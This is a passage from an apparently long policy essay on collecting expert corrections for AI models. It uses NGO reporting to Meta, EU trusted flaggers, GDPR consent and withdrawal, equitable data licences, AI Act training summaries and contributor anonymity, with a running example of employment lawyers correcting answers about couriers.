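The developer can then calculate how much the choice of definition changes a model's score. Suppose 80 of 1,000 prompts concern sexual violence that is not a crime. If a model responds safely to 90% of the other prompts but only 50% of these, it scores 90% under the legal definition and 86.8% under the contributors' definition. Publishing both scores would show readers where the model is weak without requiring them to agree on a definition.

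The same approach would work for the courier. When a caseworker changes "self-employed" to "bogus self-employed", the record can list the contract terms and working practices that support the change, and note separately that she thinks the law should protect such couriers. A second lawyer could then dispute either part.

### Reporting harmful posts to Meta

Meta has a channel through which "trusted partners", many of them NGOs, report dangerous posts on Facebook and Instagram and ask it to restore accounts. These reports resemble correction data because the partner tells a company that its systems have misjudged something and explains why. One partner tried to explain that a post telling people to "go kiss" a named man was a call to kill him, but found that Meta was not interested.

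Meta does not pay partners for this work. Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023) reviewed the programme with the help of 24 of its 465 partners. Internews, a nonprofit that supports independent media, is also a partner and receives money from Meta for other work. Internews chose partners it already knew because Meta declined to tell the others about the review.

Almost all of these partners had at some point waited more than a month for a reply. Internews once waited 232 days for a decision about posts that incited violence against LGBT people. After Russia's invasion in 2022, partners in Ukraine usually heard back within 72 hours, while those in Ethiopia, which was also at war, often waited weeks or months. Two partners stopped submitting reports because of the delays. Others messaged Meta employees they knew, which favoured organisations with good contacts. One partner said, "Our motivation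 is entirely dependent on the response we get from Facebook."

A prompt decision is the main reward for someone who reports a post because she wants it removed. A caseworker who corrects a model may feel the same way, but the result of her work is harder to see. The developer could tell her whether it accepted the correction, and later show her how a new version of the model answers the same question.

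Meta replied that the review covered a small sample and did not give an accurate picture of the programme. Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel*, updated in February 2025, gives much better figures:

| | April–June 2022 | April–June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Items reported | over 11,800 | over 49,200 |
| Median time to a final response | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
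| Items referred to the policy team | over 40 | over 600 |

These figures and the partners' complaints can both be accurate. Meta told Internews that it received about 1,000 reports a month, or roughly two per partner. At that rate, a partner makes about 24 reports a year, and if each has a 19% chance of taking more than five days, the partner is 99% likely to have at least one such delay. One frequent user of the channel told Internews that most replies now came within five days, but about a fifth took weeks or never arrived. A median does not reflect the delays in that fifth, which may include the cases that need the most judgment.

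In 2024 Meta referred about 1.2% of reported items to the people who write its rules, up from 0.3% (last row). In these cases, an NGO's knowledge might change a rule as well as a single decision. A developer that collects corrections could similarly track how often they lead it to change its guidelines.

### Trusted flaggers under European law

Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives a similar role a legal basis. National regulators can make an organisation a "trusted flagger" if it has expertise in a type of illegal content, is independent of online platforms, and submits notices diligently, accurately and objectively. Platforms must give its notices priority, but they still decide whether to remove anything. A flagger must publish a report at least once a year, and it can lose its status if its notices are inaccurate or poorly supported.

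Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed representatives of seven flaggers in late 2025. One organisation had spent more than 200 hours, about five weeks of full-time work, on its application for flagger status over six or seven months. The status brought no extra funding, so staff often fitted the work around their other duties. Each platform had its own reporting process. Meta accepted 20 links at a time, and another platform accepted ten through a page that expired after an hour. The researchers spoke only to flaggers who volunteered, and not to platforms or regulators, but several organisations described the same problems.

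The accuracy condition works best for clear cases. A flagger that deals with intellectual property reported a very high success rate, and said that such content is "more black and white" than political content. Suppose an organisation sends 90 clear notices and ten doubtful ones, and platforms uphold 98% of the clear notices and half of the doubtful ones. Platforms then reject 6.8% of the total. If the organisation stops sending doubtful notices, the rejection rate falls to 2%. A regulator that measured accuracy this way would discourage flaggers from reporting the cases where their expertise matters most.

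A better approach is to examine how the organisation reaches its conclusions. The Belgian regulator BIPT's *trusted flaggers list of supporting documents for application* includes internal guidelines that show how the applicant identifies and checks illegal content. A developer could likewise judge a lawyer's work on couriers by her sources and reasoning instead of by how often reviewers agree with her.

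Independence is harder to define. One flagger told Sekwenz and colleagues that it had to show it received little or no money from platforms. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 are more lenient. They state that financial support from platforms is "not, in itself, incompatible" with independence, according to Euroconsumers (2026), a consumer group that welcomes this part of the draft. The Belgian regulator asks for a description of all funding sources and for agreements showing that sponsors do not influence decisions.

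Governments, as well as money from platforms, can threaten trusted flaggers' independence. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers* criticises the draft for requiring flaggers to disclose only how they stay independent of platforms. It also recommends that public reports show which flaggers are government bodies. In October 2026 the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, should seek trusted flagger status. Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* that 28 rights organisations objected because Frontex could also ask national authorities to order platforms to remove content. They fear that platforms would treat its notices as orders.

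A developer that collects corrections could ask each organisation who funds it, whether the developer is among its funders, and whether it campaigns on the subject. The developer should not exclude a union for saying that it wants the law on couriers to change, but it could seek a second opinion from someone with different commitments.

By 6 November 2026 there were 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states, nearly twice as many as the 46 that Sekwenz and colleagues counted a year earlier. Priority treatment therefore seems to be enough reward for some organisations. But the list includes copyright holders, anti-piracy firms and financial regulators, which have their own reasons and budgets for this work. Small NGOs may find the work harder to afford. Tech Policy Press' *The Difficult Life of Trusted Flaggers* also warns that flaggers can become targets of political attacks, a risk mainly for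 those who report contested speech.

The rules are also unsettled. A Commission study in May 2026 found 47 voluntary schemes in addition to the legal one, 31 of them run by platforms (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*). The Commission planned to adopt its final guidelines in the second half of 2026, but they were still in draft when Jahangir wrote on 18 November.

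### Paying the organisation or the person

These programmes differ in who receives the reward and who has the final say:

| Programme | Reward | Recipient | Who decides what to do with the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplify | Pay, certificates or authorship | Individuals | The project team |
| Tattle's Hindi prompts | Hourly pay and leftover funds | Individuals | Tattle and its funder |
| Tattle's slur list | Payment for partnership | Four media organisations | Tattle |
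| Meta's trusted partners | Access to a special channel, and donations for some | Organisations | Meta |
| EU trusted flaggers | Priority for notices | Organisations | Platforms |

For the slur list, Tattle paid four feminist media organisations whose staff joined weekly sessions. A sensible rule is to pay whoever gives up the time, so paying the organisation makes sense when staff contribute during working hours. A legal clinic that sends a caseworker to six 90-minute workshops loses nine hours, more than a day of advice to clients, and is not compensated if the developer pays her directly. If she attends in the evening, she gives up her free time and goes unpaid if the developer pays only the clinic.

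Paying an organisation can also cover supervision and counselling, and the work can continue if one person leaves. But managers may choose who takes part and expect participants to defend the organisation's position. A caseworker who thinks that some couriers really are self-employed may say so more readily if the developer pays her personally and doesn't show her answers to her employer. Paying individuals also brings in freelancers and retired lawyers, whom a contract with a clinic would leave out.

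Some of Meta's partners thought it should compensate them, while others feared that payment would compromise their integrity and make it harder to criticise the company. Meta says it has made donations since 2021 to roughly half its partners in Latin America, Asia, Africa and the Middle East, and that these are not payments for a service. However, recipients must show "consistent engagement" with the reporting channel, so an organisation that needs the money has a reason to keep sending reports even if it has little to report.

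None of the partners Internews interviewed had received money through this grants programme. If just ten of them came from eligible regions, and half of all eligible partners received grants, the chance of finding no recipients in a random sample would be about one in a thousand. The sample wasn't random, so it may have missed the recipients. Or some partners may have received donations from Meta without knowing that the money came from this programme. A written agreement stating the amount and conditions would prevent such confusion and make the funding easier to disclose.

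When NGOs contribute without pay, someone else still funds the work. The partners who reported most often tended to have monitoring projects funded by American or European governments or the United Nations. Internews argues that aid budgets were in effect subsidising Meta. A legal clinic that corrects a commercial model for free may similarly be spending donations meant to help its clients.

Company funding can also end suddenly. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme, which had paid outside organisations to review posts. Meedan, a nonprofit that had worked with many of the fact-checkers, attributed the decision to politics in *Meta divests from information integrity*. An NGO that hires staff to correct a model should ask the company to agree to a notice period before it ends funding.

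### Participation without power

Some critics think programmes like these mainly benefit the companies. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that participatory AI governance has become very good at recording what communities say without letting it limit what institutions do. It cites a survey of more than 80 papers, which found that most projects only consulted people. *The urban right to AI* (2026) applies Sherry Arnstein's 1969 city-planning scale, which ranks participation by how much power people gain. Surveys and one-off consultations fall in the middle, among the forms she considered tokenism. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of research on AI and journalism, quotes warnings about "participation washing", in which a company uses people's involvement to make its decisions look legitimate.

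Meta's programme provides some evidence for this criticism. Meta cited its in-app reporting tool as an example of deep consultation. But a partner who had suggested the tool in 2018 told Internews that Meta ignored the partner's list of requirements, didn't consult it until there was a working prototype, and ended up with a tool the partner barely uses. Meta also cited its policy on misinformation that could cause physical harm. Internews had warned during that consultation that the policy was unclear, and says the final version did not address its concerns.

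A company can reject advice in good faith. Meta argued that listening to partners does not mean revising its policies after every comment, and partners can be wrong or disagree with each other. To distinguish reasonable disagreement from tokenism, outsiders need to know what partners recommended and why the company refused. Internews proposes that both sides approve written minutes of each consultation. The equivalent for correction data would be a log of rejected corrections with a reason for each.

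The main reply to the critics is that refusing to take part leaves the errors in place. One of Tattle's contributors said that "not engaging with big tech platforms is not an option", because the companies would already have fixed the problem if they wanted to. She thought it unfair that they might get the data for free, but felt that contributing was still worthwhile if it helped women and queer people even slightly. The same argument applies to the employee in Leeds, because a model that states her notice period correctly may save her three weeks' pay, whether or not her union has any influence over the developer.

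Chandhiramowuli and colleagues accept that better datasets may reduce future harm, but argue that this does not make amends for past neglect unless the people affected can also hold companies to account. *Participatory AI* (2025) similarly describes resistance as a complement to participation when companies hold most of the power. An organisation can thus help correct a model while campaigning for regulation of its developer.

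Refusing to contribute gives a union leverage only when the developer can't easily get the same help elsewhere. Any employment lawyer can correct the notice period, so refusing to do that gives the union no leverage, and employees may get worse advice. On the courier question, the developer may want the union's case records, or its name as evidence that the answer is fair. Those are harder to replace, unless another union is willing to provide its own.

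A union could therefore correct checkable errors freely but set conditions for its help with couriers. It might require the developer to respond to each objection by a fixed date and to ask permission before using the union's name. If the developer refuses, the union can publish its own test questions and the model's answers. This would take more staff time than submitting corrections, but it would let couriers and journalists see the errors for themselves.

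## Consent, ownership and provenance in law and dataset documents

A union can set conditions on its help with couriers only if it has the right to share the material. A correction based on a real dispute involves at least four parties, and none of them can give permission for the others. They are the lawyer who writes it, the organisation that employs her, the client whose case she uses, and the couriers whose work the model will describe to other people.

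### Who can agree to what

The lawyer can agree to do the work and to let the developer use her name, but she might not own what she writes. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, British employers own the copyright in what their staff write as part of their job, unless they have agreed otherwise. A caseworker who writes corrections in office hours therefore needs her union's permission to license them, but a retired solicitor can license hers without anyone's permission.

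The employer may have already given up the choice of licence terms. According to Creative Commons' *CC Licenses Data Governance and the African Context* (2026), funders often require projects to release publicly funded research under CC BY, which lets anyone reuse a work if they credit its author, or CC0, which doesn't require credit. A clinic that has accepted a grant with this condition can't later offer the same data on stricter terms.

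Ownership covers less than contributors may expect. Copyright protects the wording of a correction but not the facts in it, such as a minimum notice period of seven weeks, so anyone may restate them. A union has more control over its case records because nobody else has them.

Clients have rights over information about themselves, but couriers as a group have almost no legal standing because data protection law mostly gives rights to individuals. For example, New Zealand's Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy (Kukutai, 2024, *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*), although many Māori regard data as a treasure that belongs to the group.

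A project that wants to ask the community has to decide who that is. Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* summarises a session in which the Kenyan lawyer Melissa Omino distinguished the communities that preserve a language from those that build datasets in it. Labour law has a similar divide between the couriers who work under the contracts and the lawyers who write the corrections. A developer could get permission from every lawyer without asking any couriers. It can't ask every courier, but it could show draft answers to a varied group, including couriers who prefer to be self-employed, and record their objections. Many may not want a bigger role, just as most of Tattle's contributors left licensing decisions to Tattle.

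### Turning a client's dispute into a training item

Suppose the employee in Leeds is a real client. The lawyer's file describes a veterinary nurse with seven and a half years' service who lost her job three weeks after returning from maternity leave and received four weeks' notice.

Solicitors in England and Wales must keep their clients' affairs confidential unless the client consents or the law requires or permits disclosure. The duty continues after the case ends and covers far more than the client's name. If the nurse settled her claim, she may also have agreed with her employer not to discuss it, and letting the lawyer use the story could break that agreement.

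Removing her name would not protect her. If 4,000 people in Leeds lost their jobs that year, 5% of them had between seven and eight years' service, and 2% worked for vets, only four people would fit the description, assuming those traits are independent. The maternity leave probably narrows it to one. Her former colleagues could recognise her from fewer details. The government also publishes employment tribunal decisions online, so if the case reached a judgment, a stranger could search for the same facts and find her name.

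The notice-period correction needs almost none of these details. The lawyer can write about "an employee with seven full years' service" and leave out the city, the job and the maternity leave. A useful example about a courier is harder to disguise, because the shift pattern, the ownership of the van and the app's penalties for refusals are the evidence of control. The company might recognise the courier from that combination. The lawyer could merge several clients into one case and label it as a composite. Before release, someone who knows the local employers should try to identify the clients. A language model with web search could also try, but pasting the file into a commercial chatbot would itself disclose its contents.

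The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose British version is nearly identical on these points, treats information as anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Replacing a name with a code is pseudonymisation, and the information remains personal data for whoever can reverse the code. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised information might not be personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone. The same records could therefore be anonymous for a developer but still personal data for the clinic that supplied them.

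Anyone who uses personal data needs a legal basis, and consent is one of six. Consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. A client who fears that her lawyer will drop her case is not free to refuse, so the clinic should ask for her consent after the case closes and accept a refusal without asking why.

The GDPR also gives special protection to data that reveals union membership. Article 9 lets a union use its members' data for its own legitimate activities, provided it doesn't disclose the data outside the union without their consent. A union relying on this rule therefore needs its members' consent, not just its executive's approval, to hand over identifiable case files.

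### Withdrawal before release, after release and after training

Under Article 7 of the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, but withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful. A contributor who withdraws can demand erasure under Article 17 if the developer has no other legal basis for keeping the data. A developer that pays contributors may rely on their contract instead of consent, so the form should state which legal basis applies.

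These rights cover personal data. The lawyer's answers are probably personal data while they are linked to her, since the Court of Justice decided in 2017 that a candidate's exam answers are. But the developer might respond to an erasure request by deleting the link and keeping the text. A contributor who wants the text deleted too should have that in her contract.

Withdrawal is simplest before release. The developer deletes the correction and any preference pairs, rubrics and reviewers' copies made from it, but it can do this only if it has kept track of them.

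Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, so after release a contributor can stop distributing her text but can't cancel the permission of those who already have copies. But the licence doesn't remove the client's data protection rights. If a developer has published personal data that it must erase, the GDPR requires it to take reasonable steps to tell others using the data. That is feasible if people had to register before downloading, but otherwise close to impossible.

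Taking down a dataset harms the other people who rely on it. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) lists several well-known resources that disappeared after release, including the Books3 collection and the Dutch model GEITje, and notes that nobody could then replicate the earlier work. LAION took down its image collection after researchers found child abuse material in it, and released it again after removing the suspected images. A steward could limit the harm by numbering its releases and leaving a dated marker in place of each item it removes.

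Deleting the correction from the dataset does not change a model already trained on it. To remove its effect reliably, the developer has to retrain the model without it. If the correction appeared only in fine-tuning, the developer can return to an earlier copy of the model and repeat only that stage.

Developers can plan for withdrawals to reduce the retraining they require. One approach is to divide the data into shares and train a separate component on each, but each component then learns from less data. With 20 shares, five random withdrawals would affect an average of about 4.5 shares, so the developer would repeat about 23% of the training. Even full retraining does not change models that other people have built from the original. Linåker and colleagues describe how users of open models fine-tune and compress them, and use them to train smaller ones.

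Machine unlearning tries to remove an item's influence without retraining the model from scratch, for example by adjusting the model until it assigns the item a low probability. For large models, the results are still approximate. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge targeted for removal, and 83% after being compressed, a routine step to make them cheaper to run. Newer methods may do better on that test, but a developer can usually show only that its own attempts to recover the item failed.

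Unlearning the notice-period correction would be pointless anyway. The rule is in the Act and on many websites, so the model would probably still know it, and if it didn't, employees would get worse advice. But the nurse's story may appear only once and could harm her, so developers should put most of their effort into removing clients' details.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, stated in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Its anonymity depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. A regulator may order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to erase the dataset or even the model.

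An honest consent form could make these promises:

- Before release, the developer will delete a withdrawn correction and everything made from it within 30 days.
- After release, it will leave the correction out of later versions and notify registered users, but it can't recall their copies.
- After training, it will leave the correction out of any training run that starts more than 30 days after the request. Existing models may keep what they learned until the developer retires them.

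A promise to "remove your data from our AI at any time" would be misleading unless the developer is prepared to retrain or withdraw its models on request.

### Licences that reserve control or benefits

Contributors can also attach conditions to the data from the start. CC BY and CC0 let a large AI company use a dataset commercially for nothing. Their great advantage is simplicity, because a small legal clinic gets the same rights without having to negotiate. But as Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, argues, equal terms favour users who already have computing power, money and staff. Three alternatives from Africa and New Zealand treat users differently:

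| Terms | Who can use the data or tool without paying | Main condition for others |
|---|---|---|
| CC BY | Everyone who gives credit | None |
| Nwulite Obodo licence | Users in countries that the World Bank does not class as high-income | Provide a benefit before use |
| Esethu licence | Researchers, other non-commercial users and African companies | Buy a commercial licence |
| Te Hiku Media's Kaitiakitanga licence for its language tools | People who sign an agreement and whose purposes fit Māori values | No access |

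The Nwulite Obodo licence lets the dataset's provider choose the benefit, which could be money, access to computers or training for local researchers. By April 2026 only one dataset used it, a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers. People who had helped create the dataset chose the licence in workshops. Sorting users by their country's income is crude, though, because the rule would require a benefit from a small charity in Portugal but, as Tarkowski notes, not from the big AI companies in China.

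Some of the terms are also hard to interpret. CIPIT, a Kenyan research centre that helped develop the licence, describes geographical limits on commercial use in its explanation, *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, but Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. Both agree that the main obligation on richer users is to share benefits. CIPIT describes the grant to users in developing countries as irrevocable, although users who break the terms lose their rights unless they fix the problem within 30 days. The licence therefore gives a community a share of the benefits but no general right to withdraw its permission.

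*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to ten hours of isiXhosa speech from eight paid speakers. All income from commercial licences must go towards new datasets in isiXhosa or other African languages. The original speakers receive no royalties, but their community could gain paid work.

The framework's financial projection looks too optimistic. It assumes that monthly licence income starts at 1% of the dataset's creation cost and rises by 20% each quarter, and it shows the dataset growing from ten hours to 893 in a year. At a constant cost per hour, that income would pay for only about 1.6 extra hours. A union hoping to fund caseworkers this way should find a paying customer before hiring anyone.

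Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that builds language technology, puts control before income. Its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* extends guardianship to models derived from the data (*kaitiaki* roughly means guardian). People who process their own recordings with Te Hiku's tools remain guardians of those recordings and decide whether Te Hiku may use them to improve its service. According to Kukutai, users must sign a binding agreement that rules out surveillance, tracking and mining Māori data, among other things. A union could similarly bar a developer from using couriers' cases to help companies write contracts that avoid worker status.

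### Enforcing a licence against a trained model

Public licences rely mainly on copyright. If the law already lets a company train on a text without permission, the company can ignore the licence's conditions. EU law allows commercial text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the right, while American courts have disagreed about when training counts as fair use. A signed contract can restrict uses that copyright allows, but it binds only the people who signed it, and someone else may obtain a copy.

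The steward must also show that the developer used the data. A model that correctly answers "seven weeks" could have learned it from another source. The steward could include a few accurate corrections with very unusual wording and test whether the model completes them suspiciously well, but this test would probably not detect use of the data if the developer paraphrases its training data.

Courts have disagreed about what a trained model contains. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model was not an "infringing copy", because it did not store the pictures. A week later a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Both were first-instance rulings. Even the Munich approach would hardly help an expert who contributed a short correction if the model never reproduces its wording.

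Tarkowski treats the enforcement of benefit sharing as an open question. The safest approach for a union is to sign a contract before handing anything over. The contract could let the union inspect training records, set a payment for misuse, and require the developer to stop offering any model trained in breach of the terms. A developer is likely to accept such terms only for material that is hard to replace, such as case records.

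### What the EU's training summary reveals

EU law gives contributors some information about what data developers used. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025.

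A lawyer would still struggle to find her work in a summary. The required detail depends on how the developer got the data:

- For data that people label on the developer's commission, or human feedback for reinforcement learning, the developer writes a general description.
- For data under a commercial licence from its owners, it ticks "yes" and states the type, such as text.
- For other private datasets from third parties, it names the main ones only if they are publicly known.
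- For public datasets, it names each one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type it used.

Suppose a union publishes 5,000 corrections of about 400 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), or two million tokens. A developer that trains on ten trillion tokens of public text has to name only the datasets larger than 300 billion tokens, a threshold 150,000 times the size of the union's dataset. The developer doesn't have to state what it paid, who took part, or whether the contributors had a stake in the answers. Corrections used only as test items are not training content, so the summary doesn't have to cover them.

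Orr (2026) makes a broader version of this criticism in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, arguing that a list of contents leaves out the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset. The Commission had the narrower aim of helping people exercise their legal rights while protecting trade secrets, and the template does make developers reveal many of the websites they scraped.

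Early compliance was poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, before enforcement had started, and none came from a major developer. Under new powers described in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may help contributors more than the summaries do, but the office does not check whether a developer used a particular work.

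### A record for the notice-period correction

The developer can keep much better records than the law requires. A provenance record for the notice-period correction might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Author | Contributor 17, whose identity the steward has checked |
| Qualification | Solicitor with nine years in employment law |
| Jurisdiction | England, Wales and Scotland |
| Date of legal check | 4 December 2026 |
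| Source | Employment Rights Act 1996, section 86(1)(b) |
| Client material | None; the facts are invented |
| Interests | Employed by a union that campaigns on courier status |
| Reward | £20 to the author for an accepted item |
| AI assistance | A chatbot shortened the answer, and the author checked it against the Act |
| Reviews | Contributor 31 accepted it without changes; no audit yet |
| Permitted uses | Training and testing, but no use of the union's name |

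Each field can help the developer find a different problem. The date identifies corrections on unfair dismissal that predate the change on 1 January 2027. The author codes would show if one person had written 3,000 of 5,000 items. If 4% of corrections by people on piece rates concern couriers, compared with 30% by people on day rates, piece rates may be encouraging contributors to choose easy questions. The two groups could differ in other ways, so the developer should also check whether the same people choose different questions when their pay changes.

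The interests field is most useful for contested answers. If 80% of union lawyers but only 20% of employers' lawyers begin their answers with apps' control over couriers, the emphasis clearly depends on who writes the answer. The developer still has to decide what to do about that, but it won't mistake a large group of similar lawyers for a consensus.

Contributors fill in much of the record themselves, and some will lie. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer can still write "no AI assistance". The reward entry should therefore be taken from payment records, and the steward should check qualifications. Reviewers shouldn't reject work only because a contributor admits to using AI, since that would teach others to hide it.

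Existing dataset documentation partly covers payment and provenance. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a widely used proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, includes a question about how the people who collected the data were paid. But the answer describes the whole dataset, so it can't show whether piece-rate items differ from the rest. Langlais and colleagues documented individual items in Common Corpus, a collection of about two trillion tokens. They recorded a web address and licence for the vast majority of it, which lets users filter out material they don't want. Their texts are mostly in the public domain, so they had less need to record contributors' rewards or interests.

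The Nwulite Obodo project adds a "split sheet", on which contributors agree at the start who did what and what percentage each contributed. If a caseworker supplies the facts and a lawyer writes the answer, the sheet can credit both. Records also need to stay with the data. A New Zealand government lab puts the licence and attribution inside the image, report or video, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. For corrections, a permanent item number on every copy would link it to its records and help the developer find all the copies when someone withdraws.

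### Named credit and the risk of retaliation

A detailed record can also help someone punish its author. In 2009 Britain's data protection regulator uncovered a blacklist of 3,213 construction workers, many of them union activists, which more than 40 companies had used to vet job applicants. A public list of people who correct models' answers about workers' rights could be used the same way. In some countries the danger comes from the state, as Amplify's contributors in Uganda feared.

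But anonymity takes away the public credit that many contributors want, and readers can't judge an anonymous author's expertise. The organizers of a fully anonymous project also can't tell whether ten corrections come from ten people or from one person with ten accounts.

A reasonable compromise is to separate the identity check from the public record. A steward confirms a lawyer's name and professional registration, then gives her a pseudonym. The developer and the public know her only as "Contributor 17", but can see how much she wrote and how often reviewers accepted it. The steward can confirm her work privately to a future employer, and she can reveal her name later if she feels safe.

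A pseudonym protects a contributor less if the rest of her record is specific. Suppose 15 of a project's 40 contributors are English solicitors, five of those 15 work for unions, and two of those five specialise in migrant couriers. Publishing all these details about one of the two leaves only two candidates, and an employer who knows her may recognise her style. The steward could publish only her profession and country, which leaves 15 candidates, and give the developer the full record under a duty of confidentiality. Outsiders would then need summary figures to check for bias, because the fields that best reveal an author's outlook are often the ones that identify her.

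The steward's list of names is the other weak point. Hackers could steal it, a court could order its disclosure, or an employee could leak it. Encrypting the list and limiting access to a few staff reduce the risks of theft and leaks, but not the risk of a court order. Bank and tax records may connect a contributor to the project even if the list stays secure.

This is probably enough protection for most British lawyers. If a contributor could go to prison, the steward should delete the link between her name and pseudonym as soon as it has checked her qualifications, or never record it. She could not then claim credit through the steward later, but she could still withdraw her work without giving her name by using a secret code she keeps for each item.
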